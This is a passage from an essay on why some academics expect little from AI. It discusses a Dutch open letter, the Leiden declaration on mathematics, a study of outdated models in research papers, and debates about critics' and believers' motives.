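Academics' hostility to the companies is easier to document, because some of them have expressed it in a signed open letter. In *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and about thirty others, in fields from microbiology to literature, ask Dutch universities to ban AI from student assignments, keep it out of their software and reconsider financial ties with AI companies. They write that the technologies "do not have the advertised capacities", and that a chatbot's output is at best "accidentally true".

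Guest and van Rooij also worked on the claimed proof that learning to be human-like is intractable, so their low opinion of AI doesn't rest only on dislike of the industry. The letter also shows that deflationists aren't necessarily complacent. They think AI stops students from learning to think, adds convincing falsehoods to scholarship and gives control of universities to companies that don't care about them.

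A longer paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), compares AI to tobacco, combustion engines and social media, which society adopted too easily and now regrets. The comparison is a good reason to distrust what companies say about safety, but it does little to show that AI doesn't work. Combustion engines worked as their makers promised, and they changed the climate because they were so useful. If AI resembles them, the signatories should expect it to be powerful.

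Their alarm does need AI to be capable of something, since a tool can't erode students' skills unless it does work they would otherwise have done. This is consistent with doubting AI's value to scholars, because a chatbot could write an essay good enough to pass without being any use to a scholar. But in a statement Radboud University published about the paper, the researchers made the stronger claim that AI can't produce real academic work of quality. That claim has been untenable since the autumn of 2026, at least in mathematics.

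*Against the "Against"* (2025), a reply on the blog Replication Index drafted with help from ChatGPT, objects that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. Their title seems to leave room for critical use, but their demands leave less, since a ban on AI in assignments also applies to students who check every sentence. The journal version that Guest and colleagues published in May 2026 sets out to reject the idea that "we must embrace the future". That is a fair point about choice, but universities can't settle whether AI will become more capable by refusing to buy it.

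### The mathematicians' warning

In June 2026 mathematicians issued a warning about hype that those who accuse academics of complacency might mistake for the same kind of rejection. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany and colleagues. In a recommendation to governments headed "Don't believe the hype", the declaration warns that the industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, and advises officials to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. It also calls for much more public oversight of the industry.

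Terence Tao signed the Leiden Declaration and commented, "I wholeheartedly endorse the statements and recommendations", according to the Hacker News thread *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. In his announcement, Tao (2026) explained that he had commented on an early draft but hadn't been in the working group. He worried that "increasingly powerful AI" can pursue the goals mathematicians state openly, such as solving famous problems, at the expense of goals they have never written down.

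Tao's signature is therefore not evidence that he doubts AI's abilities. The Leiden Declaration also urges mathematicians to keep up with what the tools can do, and their professional bodies to prepare for claims of major results by unconventional means. This was good advice, given three months before OpenAI's announcement about Navier–Stokes. Silicon Reckoner (2026), the blog of a member of the working group, describes the authors' relations to AI as "extremely varied", and the same is true of the signatories. On the declaration's *Signatories* page, which lists 4,443 names, one mathematician compares using AI in mathematics to using it to write poetry, while the Kazakhstan Mathematical Society calls AI an important driver of progress.

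"Don't believe the hype" would have been a poor forecast for mathematics that autumn, because the results were real. The more specific warnings were more accurate. Alper and colleagues had said that formal proofs shift the difficulty to translating between the computer's version and the human one, and OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs turned out not to match.

### Old models in new papers

The best-documented explanation for low expectations is outdated evidence, not complacency. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, while a paper may take a year to appear, so academics are often reading about systems that better ones have already replaced. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this problem using 18,574 papers, identified from 112,303 records, that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. It compared the best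 model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. This lag is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and has been growing by about four points a year. Delay is only part of the cause. Researchers often test a cheaper model when a better one from the same family is available, or don't report whether they turned on its reasoning mode. Yet about 52% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented but typical example, in which doctors test a small, cheap model without reasoning or web search, and the abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails", so readers can't tell which model was tested.

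The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18% of the papers whose full text was available gave the date of their tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place six months before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Perhaps authors careful enough to report the date also choose better models. Or perhaps many of the other tests took place much more than six months before publication, in which case the main figure compares the tested models with some that didn't exist at the time.

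The most embarrassing finding also needs careful reading. In 2025, about 9% of the papers (810) seemed to have tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of them named such an old model. Most of the rest just wrote "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5.

Gringras and Salahshoor also tested something close to the charge of bad faith. If academics chose weak models to make AI look bad, papers with negative conclusions should have used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. The results did not confirm this. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why researchers choose the models they do, and point out that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth", since a newer model might fail the same test. Nobody has rerun the experiments with newer models to check.

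Outdated papers probably better explain why historians and doctors expect little from AI than why some AI researchers do. Historians and doctors may know AI mainly from studies and headlines, while AI researchers can try new models the day they come out.

### Little use, and the worst outputs

Kumar and colleagues say that many critics have used only models that are several years out of date. This may well be true, but they give no figures, and Kustov's description of colleagues whose view of AI dates from 2023 is also an impression. Tolentino's lack of experience with ChatGPT is documented, but she is a journalist rather than an academic, and much of her complaint was that chatbots make people lonely and dependent. She can judge that without using ChatGPT. Her lack of experience matters much more if she is judging what the models can do.

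Some academics may also have based their opinion of AI on features they never asked for. Burke, in *Academia*, complains that companies add AI to everything as a marketing hook, and that he doesn't need it to hold a Zoom meeting or read a student's essay. Someone who encounters AI mainly as a button in a PDF reader will reasonably think little of it, but has learned almost nothing about the leading models. Universities also contain plenty of enthusiasts, and Burke complains about academics who oversell AI's accuracy.

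Judging models by their worst outputs is a different mistake. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two versions of it. One is overlooking an incidental obstacle that made a capable model fail, and the other is deciding that a model lacks a skill because it exercises the skill differently from humans. Their paper is an argument about how to interpret tests, so it doesn't show how common either mistake is.

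The essayist Freddie deBoer both shows this habit and defends it. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he describes spending ten minutes trying to make ChatGPT go wrong. He misremembered two contestants on an old television show, and the model went along with the mistake. A search for errors can't show how often they occur, but deBoer argues that the rate isn't the main problem, because even a rare wild error may be intolerable in a split-second medical decision. He is right to care about the worst output in that case. Kumar and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as preparing for a doctor's appointment, and the test they propose is better for those uses. They ask whether a person would make more mistakes without the model.

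People who expect steep scaling can make the opposite mistake and judge AI by its best outputs. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is one of the best things any model has helped produce, and it is no more typical than deBoer's television contestants.

### What believers have at stake

DeBoer's essay is mainly a counter-accusation. He thinks the excitement about AI comes from a deep dissatisfaction with modern life and from the natural tendency to think that we live at the most important moment in history because it is ours. He compares believers to followers of the many religious movements that expected the world to be transformed, and to the scientists and futurists who thought the Human Genome Project would revolutionise medicine within a few years. In his view, the best prediction is always that tomorrow will be much like today.

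That is a very good bet about tomorrow but a much worse one about the next fifty years. People in Manchester in 1780 would have won it every day and still failed to foresee the Industrial Revolution. The long record of hype does make new promises less credible. *70 years of AI hype* (2025) draws attention to the quotations Guest and colleagues collected, some dating back to the 1950s. But a comparison with failed prophets is no substitute for examining the evidence, and neither is Rosenberg's comparison with grieving people.

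DeBoer's best observation is about standards of evidence. He praises an article by the blogger Scott Alexander on choosing embryos for desirable traits as patient and well researched. Near the end, Alexander wondered in passing whether people would still be growing old and getting diabetes in 2070. DeBoer was struck that such a careful writer could make so large a claim so casually. Alexander could answer that he had defended his views on AI at length in *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote. Still, writers often include claims about AI in arguments on other subjects without scrutinizing them as closely as the rest.

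The financial interests are easier to establish than the emotional ones. Company heads need investors, and the value of their own shares depends on what people expect of AI. DeBoer complains that technology journalists rely on executives and on academics who also stand to gain. Alper and colleagues note that companies have offered mathematicians well-paid jobs and computing power while universities are short of money. The Dutch signatories want scholarly debate free of industry funding. Kumar and colleagues think Musk, Altman and Amodei probably believe what they say, but have "drunk their own Kool-Aid".

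The surveys partly fit this explanation, because the heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than nearly everyone else in the field, including others in industry. But the belief may have come first, since people who expected AGI soon had the most reason to start an AI company. Amodei, for example, helped work out the scaling laws before Anthropic existed. A sense of mission may also follow from belief. Safety researchers have built careers on the danger being real, but many presumably chose that career because they already thought it was. Money is also a poor explanation for the views of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and then accused the industry of gambling with people's lives.

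### What a motive can show

DeBoer's essay includes an example of how unreliable these guesses are. He suspected that Mounk was angry with Tolentino because Mounk used language models to do most of his writing and felt judged. Mounk denied it and called the claim libellous. DeBoer then added a note accepting the denial, though he still thought the suspicion had been natural.

Even a correct guess about someone's motive wouldn't show that their argument is wrong. Judging a claim by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't doing this, and they answer the critics' claim that using chatbots wrecks the climate by arguing that a year of heavy use causes about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American causes about 14 tonnes. Whether this defeats the argument against personal use depends on whether the figures are right, not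 on whether the critics are anxious about their jobs. Kumar and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that people worried about data centres only once AI had annoyed them for other reasons. By their own account, the environmental toll may double or triple within five years, which is a good reason for the worry to have grown.

A critic's motive matters when we have to take their word. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to be overrated or not. A critic with no stake would call it overrated 90% of the time if it was and 20% of the time if it wasn't, so hearing that critic call it overrated should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that it is from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. A critic who is desperate for AI to fail might call it overrated 90% of the time if it was and 80% of the time if it wasn't, so the estimate should rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8),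 or about 53%.

A strong motive makes a person's testimony nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make that testimony evidence for the other side. AI's capabilities don't depend on whether professors are defensive or executives are greedy. This discounting also applies only to bare opinions, since a critic's motive hardly matters if they supply an experiment that others can repeat.

*The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models* suggests that three common biases may affect both people who see the models as a step towards AGI or even consciousness and people who dismiss them as tricks. The biases are cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash), wishful thinking, and the illusion of understanding something in depth. To avoid dissonance, for example, a lecturer who has refused on principle to use AI may prefer to think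 that it is useless, and an engineer who gave up a secure job to build it may need to believe that it will change the world. Someone who couldn't say how a network predicts anything can feel that "it only predicts the next word" or "it thinks the way we do" is a complete explanation. The paper presents these biases as possibilities and doesn't estimate how many people they affect. It recommends a "skeptical open mind", which is sensible but doesn't answer any of the hard questions about the evidence.

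### Where the charge fits

A charge of complacency has to be based on what someone could have known and how they responded. It fits a scholar who tests one cheap model in 2026 and draws conclusions about what AI in general can't do, without mentioning that better models exist. It also fits a reader who relies on such papers to dismiss a serious risk without checking which systems they tested. Neither case requires a hidden motive, and either person could correct the mistake in an afternoon.

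Complacency fits less well as an explanation where people have seen little change. In *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), a forum by Bender, Rosenzweig and colleagues, Mounk himself wrote that AI's immediate impact was still small enough for people to pretend it wouldn't transform the world. Someone who gives a lot of weight to that small impact may be wrong about the future, but they aren't denying anything they can already see.

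The charge of complacency is wrong about the Dutch signatories if it means they are unconcerned about AI. They don't mention extinction, but they were writing to university boards about teaching and research, so it would be unfair to infer much from that omission. The charge is also wrong about the mathematicians, who asked their colleagues to follow the technology closely and governments to regulate it.

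Mounk is, by his own account, one of the clearest cases. He thinks AI could end material scarcity or make humanity obsolete, and that its importance is, if anything, underrated. But he admits that he finds it hard to act on this belief, and that most articles in Persuasion, the magazine he runs, don't mention AI.
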